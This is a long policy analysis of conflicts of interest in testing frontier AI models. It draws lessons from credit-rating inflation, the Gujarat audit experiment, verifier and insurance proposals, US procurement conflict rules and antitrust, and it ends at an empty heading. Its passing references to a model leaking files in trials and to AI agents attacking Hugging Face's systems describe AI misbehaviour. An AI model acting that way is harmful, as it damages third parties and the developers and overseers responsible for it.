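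In CDO ratings, leniency could enter when an agency adjusted its own model's result. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and compared the AAA slice that one agency's model supported with the slice the agency approved. In the 2009 draft of the paper, 84 percent of the agency's adjustments enlarged the AAA slice, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percent of the whole deal. The weakest fifth of deals got the largest increase. The model supported an AAA slice of 42.6 percent for them, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing for the strongest fifth.

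Neither the manager's experience nor added protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. Together with a second departure from the agency's own standards, the adjustments left the average AAA slice with only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight steps lower.

Griffin and Tang can't show that fees caused this, because they had no comparison group of CDOs whose ratings investors had paid for. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests they were trying to keep the business. An AI evaluator makes a similar adjustment when it decides, for example, that 6 leaks in 400 trials came from a glitch in the test setup. A regulator should therefore ask an evaluator for the raw result, the final judgment and a written reason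 for any difference.

Adding evaluators may not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative. In one version of the analysis, in industries where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

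Becker and Milbourn considered whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in those industries, so that explanation looks weak. Becker and Milbourn suggest, among other explanations, that an agency expecting less future profit has less reason to protect its reputation. The result is still disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

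### When the judge and the judged share an owner

In 1984 a bank wanted to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

A milder version of the problem arose when Moody's became a listed company in October 2000. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of it over the next decade. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P or Fitch did to bonds from companies in which those two firms had also invested heavily.

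The 2015 draft, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, reports that across 9,550 new bonds, Moody's rated the connected companies almost half a notch higher relative to S&P, where a notch is one step on the scale. The difference grew with the size of the shareholder's investment and how long the shareholder had held it. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's was 71 days slower. Moody's had not favored these companies before it was listed, and Kedia and colleagues found no sign that its higher ratings reflected better information.

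Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. Kedia and colleagues do not show that either shareholder asked for anything, but nobody needed to ask, because large shareholdings are public. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint that used a different method, also found lasting inflation in the ratings of Berkshire's companies.

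Moody's rating of bonds from companies in which Berkshire had invested is the closest precedent for an AI evaluator with ties through ownership. Berkshire held about a sixth of Moody's on average and did not control it. A cloud company that owned a sixth of a test lab and a large stake in a developer would be in a similar position, even if it had no votes in the developer. The European Union once considered stopping agencies from rating securities issued by any shareholder with 10 percent or more of the agency. That rule would not have applied to the Moody's case, because Berkshire itself did not issue the bonds. A rule for AI should therefore cover every developer in which the evaluator's large shareholders have a substantial stake.

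### The arithmetic of shopping for a pass

A developer can benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are five evaluators, each wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer may try all five, the chance that they all catch the fault is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the unsafe model gets at least one pass 41 percent of the time.

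Now suppose that 30 of every 100 models have a serious fault and that sound models always pass. If each model goes to one evaluator picked at random, 73 models pass, and 3 of those (4 percent) are faulty. If developers can shop among evaluators, about 82 pass, and 12 of those (15 percent) are faulty. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the developer shopped for it.

A developer gains less from shopping among evaluators if they all make the same mistakes. If all five run identical tests, a model that fails the first will fail the rest. But evaluators may also differ in strictness. If one wrongly passes 30 percent of unsafe models and the other four each wrongly pass 5 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but a developer that knows which one is lenient can hire it without trying the others.

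A partial remedy is to make developers register every evaluation before it starts and publish every result. Few people would be misled by one pass published alongside four failures. In the first example, the chance that all five evaluators would wrongly pass the same model is 1 in 100,000. But a developer could still sound out evaluators informally before registering anything, much as banks ran the rating software before choosing an agency. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator prevents this.

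### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers have tested that remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they hired and paid. Auditors had to be certified, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

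Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
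3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. The clearest sign of invention was the number of readings that fell just inside the limit, as these figures for airborne particles show:

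| Share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come just from bringing in more honest firms.

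About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened or ordered closures, or cut off utilities, in over 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just over it. An AI regulator should likewise expect honest reports to change what developers do mainly where a bad report has consequences.

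Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without auditing more accurately, and if plants could choose their auditors, one known for leniency would still win clients. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

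AI tests are in one respect easier to check than factory smoke, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model and a second team can rerun the same test months later. But rechecks would catch false measurements more reliably than they would catch lenient judgments. A pollution reading can be compared with a legal limit, whereas two competent teams can agree on a model's failure rate and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

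A regulator doesn't need many rechecks to catch an evaluator reporting false results. If 20 percent of the evaluator's results are false, and a recheck always exposes a false one, ten random rechecks have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 5 percent are false, ten rechecks have a 40 percent chance, and the regulator needs 45 for a 90 percent chance. An evaluator may write only a few reports a year on frontier models, so the regulator should sample the individual test results in those reports.

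### Why credit rating never got random assignment

American regulators tried milder remedies for credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid up front, so an agency would be paid even if it gave an unwelcome rating.

The SEC relied on Rule 17g-5, which it expanded in 2009. The rule bans some conflicts of interest, such as a rating agency rating a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue. When a bank hires an agency to rate a CDO or similar product, the rule also requires the bank to post the information it gives that agency on a website that other registered agencies can use. Rivals could then publish their own ratings and expose inflated ones, but they seldom did because nobody paid them for the work. An AI regulator that wants second opinions should budget for them as well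 as provide access.

In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new structured finance product. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless it found a better alternative. In December 2012, SEC staff published a report that set out the arguments on both sides and suggested a roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never set up the system.

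Opponents had argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. They also said that investors might take an assigned rating as government-approved, and that a board would struggle to tell which agencies were accurate because defaults are rare and slow to arrive. The Gujarat experiment offers an answer to the first objection because it paid auditors more for accuracy. The objection about judging accuracy is weaker for AI, since a second team can rerun many tests within days. The concern about apparent government approval also applies to AI, so an assigned evaluator should state plainly in its report that the regulator chose it but did not endorse the model.

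Some economists defend issuer-pays. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that it gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that even in the crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. That shows the agencies could rank securities, but not that they set the AAA threshold correctly, and a release decision depends on where the threshold is set. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but doubts that removing the issuer's choice would be enough to make them accurate.

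Having users pay the evaluator creates a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research finding that raters paid by investors favored ratings that suited their clients' holdings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An army that has already built its systems around a model might likewise prefer an evaluator that finds nothing wrong with it.

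### Verifiers that developers would choose

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to assess AI developers' safety practices. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield's work on regulatory markets, in which the government sets the results it wants and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. The main paper on the subject, *Regulatory Markets*, has a co-author from Anthropic. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which developers volunteer for verification and get a trusted mark and more legal certainty in return.

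The case for IVOs is that legislators and agencies know less about frontier models than developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests as models change. Fathom also stresses that separate organizations would build the model, test it and set the standard. This would be an improvement on an integrated firm testing itself.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under the leading proposals developers would typically choose and pay their own independent verification organization (IVO). Weil expects IVOs to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Connecticut's new pilot allows up to five IVOs. A lenient IVO is more valuable to a developer if its certificate also helps the developer in court. If verification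 is voluntary, a developer that expects to fail can choose not to take part.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the license of an IVO that passes everyone. Weil answers that catching a lenient IVO takes the same expertise the government lacks, which was the reason for using IVOs. Evidence from Gujarat supports both sides. Auditors there could already lose their certification before the experiment, and they still falsified 29 percent of readings. But the remedy required only that a second group of competent people repeat a random sample of the work, so officials didn't need to understand pollution better than the auditors did. Few people could do this for frontier AI, so rechecks would be expensive, but they would cost far less than a government agency that did all the testing.

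*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece by a Fathom author, compares independent verification to a crash test. The comparison is a reason not to let developers choose their evaluators, because the best-known private crash tests in the US come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, not carmakers.

Lawmakers could keep licensed IVOs but change who picks them. Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, developers would contribute to a common fund that pays for independent assessments. A regulator could combine such a fund with the Gujarat method. The regulator would draw an IVO at random from those with the right skills and no ties to any part of the integrated firm, pay it a fee fixed in advance, and have another group repeat some of the tests. The developer could object to the choice for a stated reason, such as a risk to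 its secrets, but could not propose a replacement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of frontier AI surely would.

If only two IVOs remain after the regulator excludes those with ties to the developer, the developer can guess which one will evaluate it, but it still can't reward a lenient one with next year's contract. A procurement officer can copy most of this arrangement without a new law by choosing the evaluator and having the developer pay the fee into an account that the officer controls. The main conflict of interest then becomes the officer's wish to see the model delivered, so someone outside the purchasing team should choose the evaluator.

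### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil would have insurers do the job of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every frontier developer would have to buy liability insurance, and its insurer would inspect it or hire specialists to do so. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay for the mistake through claims, whereas an IVO would lose at most its reputation or license. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires expertise in AI.

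Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who would have to pay if a new electrical device burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. A rogue AI model, however, may attack a company that never bought it.

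Each policy would last a year, and a new frontier training run or a release of the model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a model was, which would give developers a reason to disclose more. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers gain from reducing risks after selling a policy, as when car insurers fund safety training or monitor driving.

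Insurance works badly for catastrophes because policies cap what the insurer pays. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion expects to pay only $2 million a year, so its premium reflects 4 percent of the expected harm. Weil accepts that insurers have little more at stake than a paid auditor for extreme risks, and would keep public oversight for those.

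Insurers also lack information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price risk rather than reduce it, and had never built the means to verify their customers' precautions. Weil's insurers would have an easier task in one way, since they would deal with only a handful of developers and could refuse to cover any that denied them access. But a developer would still choose its insurer, and an insurer eager for business could charge too little for years before a rare loss exposed the mistake.

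An insurer also has little reason to tell anyone what it finds. In the hypothetical e-mail case, it would want the firm to find and patch the fault, because a leak could lead to a claim, but it would not want earlier victims to learn that they had grounds to sue. Weil therefore wants insurers to be required to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones.

Integrated firms raise further difficulties:

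- **Self-insurance.** Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary. An integrated firm that did so would be back to judging itself, so the law would have to require an outside insurer.
- **Shareholdings.** Insurers invest their premiums, often in shares. Berkshire Hathaway, the Moody's shareholder, is itself a major insurer. An insurer with a large stake in a developer's cloud partner would have the kind of tie that Kedia and colleagues studied.
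- **Military work.** Liability policies commonly exclude war, so an insurer might have no money at stake in how the model behaved in combat.

Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make every developer liable for part of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them causes. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done despite competing for clients. Rivals would be expert inspectors with money at stake, but they might also exaggerate one another's faults to win customers, or keep quiet about a fault they all shared.

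For losses too large for private insurers, Trout (2024) proposes mandatory government insurance that charges each developer according to its risk. The government would then have a financial reason to judge the danger accurately, but setting the price would take expertise that Weil hoped the government could do without. Trout concedes that this reasoning fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

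## Stopping a contractor from judging its own product

US procurement law has long had rules for contractors that advise the government on things they also sell, a problem it calls an organizational conflict of interest. Even without a new AI law, a military buyer can use these rules to keep a developer from evaluating its own model, but only under some types of agreement.

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases. Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) quotes its definition of a conflict of interest, which covers a firm that "because of other activities or relationships with other persons" can't give impartial advice, or might not be able to. Because the possibility is enough, the government doesn't have to prove that anyone was biased.

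### Three kinds of conflict

A firm has unequal access to information when its work on one government contract gives it nonpublic facts that could help it win another. Suppose the integrated firm hosts a classified network on which the army runs a competitor's model. The firm's engineers can see how heavily the army uses that model and how often the service fails. If the army later invites bids for a replacement, the firm will have usage and failure data that no other bidder has.

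Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it may want. A developer that advises the Pentagon on AI strategy might recommend a security test that its own model passes and a competitor's fails. The competition would be unfair even if the developer sincerely thought it was the best test.

Impaired objectivity is the most important of the three for safety. It arises when a contractor's advice could affect its other interests, for instance because it has to assess its own work or that of an affiliate or competitor. The hypothetical firm would have this conflict if the army paid the firm's test lab to decide whether 6 leaks in 400 trials made the firm's own model unfit for use.

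### The sister company that tested the code

Losing bidders can challenge a contract award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO's *Solutions71, LLC* (2025) concerned an $18.2 million order that the Air Force awarded to DDC IT Services to maintain mapping software. DDC's sister company, Diné Source, already reviewed and tested the software's code under a separate Air Force contract, so one subsidiary would be checking the other's work.

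The Air Force's contracting officer, the official responsible for the award, investigated and found no conflict. Diné Source compared the code with standard parameters, a government team then tested it, and the government made the final decision. GAO upheld the protest. Giving the government the final decision doesn't remove the risk that self-interest will distort the advice it receives. The officer had also considered only code testing and overlooked Diné Source's duty to recommend changes to the mapping program.

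GAO presumes harm once a potential conflict exists, so it made no finding that Diné Source had given biased advice. It recommended that the Air Force investigate properly and then deal with any conflict or consider waiving the rule, but it did not recommend canceling the order.

Six months earlier, in *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025), GAO had upheld a similar protest over a $225 million order to support the Army's Global Cyber Center. The winner, Peraton, was already helping the center's parent command write security procedures and assess weaknesses. Under the order, Peraton would also be managing the center, so it could have ended up reporting on whether an outage there was serious enough to escalate.

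Peraton had told the Army it knew of no conflict. It later said only government staff provided certain intelligence support to the cyber centers, although its contract assigned that work to Peraton. The contracting officer relied on Peraton's answers without analyzing the two contracts. An auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing both work statements and marking every task in one that involves assessing work done under the other.

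*Solutions71* was the third protest GAO had sustained on this ground in six months, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026). But protesters need "hard facts" rather than suspicion, and GAO usually defers to an agency that has seriously considered the conflict. PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Another Offeror Had an Impaired Objectivity OCI* describes a Lockheed Martin case in which GAO accepted that the agency's own later review had mitigated the problem. A buyer that relies on such a review should be able to show who does it and what they check. For an AI model, that would mean government testers who can rerun the developer's tests and an official who signs the results.

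### Why a firewall can't remove a firm's stake

A contracting officer has to avoid, neutralize or mitigate a significant conflict before awarding the contract.

To avoid a conflict, the officer can refuse to give one firm both jobs or can design the work to require no subjective judgment. A lab that only counts how often a model leaks files has less room for bias than one that decides whether the leak rate is acceptable. To neutralize a conflict, the officer can bar an adviser and its affiliates from competing for the resulting work until a set date, so they have less to gain from slanting their advice. To mitigate a conflict, the officer can let the firm keep both jobs but reduce the risk, usually through a promise to step aside from certain decisions and a firewall (rules that stop people or information from passing between two parts of the firm).

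A contractor can fix unequal access to information by separating the employees who have it from the team that writes the bid, because the harm depends on the information reaching that team. Diné Source's staff had attended daily and weekly meetings about the mapping program, and one had suggested what qualifications the next contractor should have. But DDC IT stated that none of them had worked on its bid or exchanged information with the bid team, so GAO rejected that part of the protest. GAO (2001) upheld an earlier protest involving Johnson Controls because no meaningful procedures kept the informed employees away from the bid team.

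A firewall does almost nothing about impaired objectivity. GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008) concerned SRA, which won a contract to run computer systems for the Drug Enforcement Administration. The work included reviewing designs that SRA produced under another contract. SRA offered to separate the two teams, but GAO called a firewall "virtually irrelevant" because both teams would still have a reason to benefit SRA. GAO saw a conflict even though praising the designs would not have brought SRA any work building them, because criticizing them could damage the company's performance record and its chances in later competitions.

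The same is true of an AI firm. Suppose the Pentagon pays the integrated firm $5 million a year for advice on AI risk and $100 million a year for its model. Even without hearing from the sales team, the advisers would know that an honest warning that delayed the model by six months would postpone $50 million of revenue, ten times the yearly fee for their advice.

A promise to step aside doesn't always resolve a conflict of interest either. In *Leidos, Inc* (2019), GAO upheld the Air Force's decision to exclude Leidos from competing for a cloud contract because one of its subcontractors was also advising the Air Force on its wider computing strategy. That advice could affect how much work went to the cloud contract. The subcontractor offered a firewall and said it would step aside if the Air Force asked for advice about the contract, but GAO agreed with the Air Force that this wasn't enough.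 The subcontractor had a conflict if its advice could affect its other business, whether or not it was evaluating its own work. An AI developer that advises the Pentagon on how widely to use AI is in much the same position, and it could hardly step aside from every question that affects its sales.

### Northrop Grumman sells TASC

If neither a firewall nor a promise to step aside is enough, the government can make the firm give up one of the two roles. Congress did this for large weapons programs in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. Some weapons makers owned engineering businesses that advised the Pentagon on programs their owners were competing for.

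Section 207 of the Act required the Pentagon to tighten its rules. If a company was hired for systems engineering and technical assistance on a major weapons program, neither it nor its affiliates could then help build the weapon as the prime contractor or a major subcontractor. The Pentagon also had to get its engineering advice from sources independent of the prime contractor. Congress allowed exceptions so that the Pentagon could keep access to highly qualified advisers, provided their advice remained objective.

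Northrop Grumman, which builds military aircraft and satellites, owned an advisory business called TASC. In November 2009, before the Pentagon had written the new rules, Northrop agreed to sell TASC for $1.65 billion to investors led by General Atlantic and KKR, citing the government's conflict-of-interest standards as a reason. Northrop gave up about $1.5 billion in yearly sales but made an after-tax gain of about $15 million. Under its new owners, TASC could advise on programs that Northrop was competing to build.

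The sale shows that an owner can separate the roles without being ruined, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon got better advice afterward, which is much harder to measure. An AI firm's test lab might be harder to sell than TASC, because much of the lab's value may depend on access to the firm's unreleased models.

TASC has remained independent of weapons makers. It merged with Engility, another services company, in 2015, and the services company SAIC bought Engility in 2019. The conflict-of-interest rule stayed narrow. In 2010 the Defense Department (DoD) proposed new rules for its purchases in general, planning to limit them to major weapons programs once the FAR was updated. In the final version, issued that December, DoD covered only major programs and told officers to avoid restricting competition unnecessarily. Agencies proposed a broader revision of the FAR in 2011 but withdrew it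 in March 2021, largely because so much time had passed (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2021).

The 2009 rule is therefore a precedent for AI rather than a safeguard already in place. Agreements worth at most $200 million are far too small to count as major weapons programs, and software that the Pentagon buys through its special software pathway doesn't count as one at any price.

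### What is in force now

Congress returned to the subject in December 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* traces the law to an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies while working for the government. The Act requires the FAR to define the three kinds of conflict, give examples and provide standard contract clauses.

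In January 2025, the agencies proposed a rule for contracts that might involve a conflict of interest, set out in Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). Bidders would have to disclose what they knew about the conflict and say how they would deal with it. They would also have to report any conflict that arose or came to light after the award. For example, an AI developer that bought a stake in its evaluator halfway through a contract would have to tell the buyer.

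Two parts of the proposal would help an integrated firm. An officer could accept the risk of impaired objectivity if it seemed manageable and the benefits of hiring the firm outweighed it. Officers might do this often because there are so few frontier developers. The proposal also exempts purchases of commercial products and subcontracts for commercial products or services, so a developer that supplied its standard model through another defense contractor, as Anthropic did, might never have to make the disclosure.

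The proposal is not yet law, and the FAR is now undergoing a larger rewrite. Since 2025, agencies have adopted interim texts that their staff use in place of the codified rules. In November 2025, GSA, which buys goods and services for much of the government, switched to the interim Part 9, which contains the conflict rules. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* reports that the Defense Department issued many such changes in December. The 2025 conflict proposal would move the rules to Part 3, but the interim Part 3 doesn't include it. A memo from the Department of Commerce (2025) leaves the matter to "subsequent policy".

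*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that formal proposals for 16 more parts, including Part 9, followed on September 18, 2026. Comments were due by October 19, and the proposals gave no date for final rules.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAR's *Subpart 9.5*, the existing conflict rules | Still in the codified FAR in the March 2026 edition, but most agencies use interim text for Part 9 |
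| 2022 Act | In force, but it instructs regulators and does not itself set contract terms |
| January 2025 conflict proposal | Not final |
| September 2026 proposal for Part 9 | Not final |
| Rule for major weapons programs under the 2009 Act | Part of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR since 2010; an officer should check the current interim text |

GAO still hears these disputes. In July 2026, it ruled against a company whose protest included a conflict claim (*Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC*, 2026). But an officer who writes only "FAR conflict rules apply" in an AI contract invites a dispute over which version of the rules applies. The rules may also keep changing, because officials would have to review them at least every four years under the rewrite (OMB, 2026). The officer should write the chosen terms into the contract in full.

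### One firm with three jobs at the Pentagon

Suppose the integrated firm advises the Pentagon on AI risk, hosts the classified network and sells the model that runs on it. Whether the conflict rules apply to each job depends on the type of agreement used. The FAR covers ordinary procurement contracts, but Congress also lets the Pentagon use "other transactions", which generally fall outside the FAR. These are agreements for research, prototypes and some follow-on production, meant to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work.

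| Job | Conflict | Agreement type in recent cases | Do the FAR conflict rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on AI risk | Impaired objectivity; biased ground rules if the advice shapes the next purchase | Included in the 2025 prototype other transactions | No, unless the parties write them in |
| Hosting the network | Unequal access to information about competitors' models; impaired objectivity if the host reports on how models perform | Ordinary contracts for the Pentagon's 2022 cloud awards to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Yes |
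| Selling the model | Gives the firm its stake in the other two jobs | Prototype other transactions in 2025; later purchases could use either type | Depends on the agreement |

Google has held both a 2022 cloud contract and a 2025 prototype agreement, so it could face different conflict-of-interest rules for different jobs. An auditor should check which type of arrangement the Pentagon used for its May 2026 agreements on classified networks.

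Whether the FAR requires a check for conflicts depends mostly on which agreement covers the advice. If the firm gives its advice under an ordinary contract, the contracting officer must consider its model sales among its "other activities", even if it sells the model under a prototype agreement. If the advice is part of the prototype agreement, the FAR doesn't require anyone to look for a conflict. The risk-forecasting sessions are part of such an agreement, so they escape the requirement. That may be unintentional, since the Pentagon had other reasons to choose prototype agreements.

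Competitors can do little about the gap. GAO generally considers only whether an agency had the authority to use an other transaction, not whether it chose a contractor with a conflict. In 2018 it upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud award to REAN Cloud, partly because the original prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production. If an agreement provides for follow-on production and the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype, a developer whose prototype succeeds can win a much larger production deal without competing again. The developer's advice during the prototype stage could therefore affect far more spending than the original $200 million.

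By law, the ban on leaking competitors' bids and other confidential information about a competition does carry over to prototype agreements. This protects the competition, but it doesn't make a developer's advice more honest.

The Pentagon can still use the firm's forecasts as evidence, but an adviser with no model to sell should recommend whether to buy the model and how to restrict it.

An officer can write similar protections into a prototype agreement:

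1. The firm and its affiliates may supply test results, but may not decide whether their own model or a competitor's is safe enough to use.
2. The firm discloses its shareholdings, revenue shares and hosting contracts with other developers and evaluators, and reports any changes.
3. If the firm helps write the requirements for a purchase, it and its affiliates may not compete for that purchase.
4. Data about competitors' models stays behind a firewall, and the Pentagon can inspect the access logs.
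5. The same terms apply to any follow-on production agreement.

GAO is unlikely to enforce these terms, so the agreement should let the Pentagon withhold payment or end the work if the firm breaks them. Someone outside the office that wants the model should decide when to do so.

The Pentagon may struggle to find a qualified adviser with no stake in any model. Section 207 suggests handling this by allowing an exception only if a senior official explains in writing how the advice will remain objective. The official could, for example, get separate opinions from two competing developers. Each would have a reason to point out the other's faults, though both would still gain if the Pentagon bought more AI.

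## Separating the roles: what antitrust can and cannot do

A military buyer can refuse to let a developer evaluate its own model, but it can't force the developer to sell its test lab or data centers, as antitrust law sometimes can. The main US rules, set out in Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), are the Clayton Act's ban on acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition and the Sherman Act's bans on monopolization and on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Neither act is a safety law, so anyone using them to separate the four roles has to show harm to competition first.

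### Why joining host and developer can lower prices

A vertical merger joins a supplier and its customer. Economists usually worry less about vertical mergers than about mergers between competitors, because a vertical merger can remove a double markup.

Suppose hosting costs $20 per customer per month, in an example with invented figures. A developer could sign up 100 customers at a price of zero and loses one for every dollar it adds. If the host and the developer are separate firms, the host earns most by charging the developer $60 per customer. The developer then earns most by charging customers $80, and 20 sign up. A firm that owned both businesses would charge $60 and sign up 40. Customers would pay less, and total monthly profit would rise from $1,200 to $1,600.

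Separate companies can get some of this benefit by contract. Anthropic, for example, owes its cloud suppliers minimum payments, so an extra customer adds nothing to its bill until usage reaches the minimum.

The merger strengthens one incentive for safety and weakens another. The separate developer earns $20 on each extra customer and the merged firm earns $40, so the merged firm gains twice as much from a safety improvement that customers notice. But a month's delay costs the separate developer $400 and the merged firm $1,600.

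### Starving or spying on rivals

A merged firm that also hosts other developers may gain by refusing them service, charging them more or giving them its worst machines. Economists call this foreclosure. It pays only if the profit from customers who switch to the firm's own model exceeds the rent the firm loses from those developers.

SpaceX would currently struggle to profit from cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, while its own revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If SpaceX left the machines idle, it would need to capture more than half of that revenue to break even, before the cost of serving the new customers. Anthropic also has other hosts, so many of its customers would probably stay. The calculation changes if SpaceX has another tenant waiting or badly needs the machines itself.

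Jing, who worked on the FTC's partnership study, worries more about information and influence. A host may learn when a customer trains its models and what research it plans, and the host could threaten worse service at a critical moment. Jing says a host can also see model design, but that seems less certain without access to the customer's code. Jing also worries that SpaceX may compete less hard because it earns so much from Anthropic's success. That could affect safety too, because a competitor with a stake in a developer's success has less reason to publicize the developer's faults.

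Once a deal is done, antitrust law gives a rival little help. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court held a dominant ski company liable for ending a joint ticket with its smaller competitor. *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) narrowed that precedent. As Jing explains, a rival must now show that the refusal to deal sacrificed profits and that only a wish to harm competitors can explain it. A host could answer that it needed the machines for its own model. The rule also applies only to companies with monopoly power, which a host with several large competitors may not have.

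### How safety gets into an antitrust case

Competition law covers quality as well as price, and safety is a kind of quality. If two developers compete on how rarely their models leak files, a merger between them could make both models worse even if prices stay the same.

A merger can also remove a company that would have exposed a fault. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents attacking its systems in 2026. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, outsiders might never have heard about the attack.

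Courts seldom weigh such effects directly, partly because they are hard to prove. Economists can estimate a price rise from sales data, but they have no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is, and no data on faults that nobody exposed.

Precedent is the other obstacle. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), it had held that wider social benefits can't save a merger that substantially lessens competition. So courts can count a loss of safety against a merger, but they can't excuse an anticompetitive merger because it improves safety. An integrated firm that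 promised to fix faults faster would have to show that faster fixes made it a better competitor.

### What the authorities have decided

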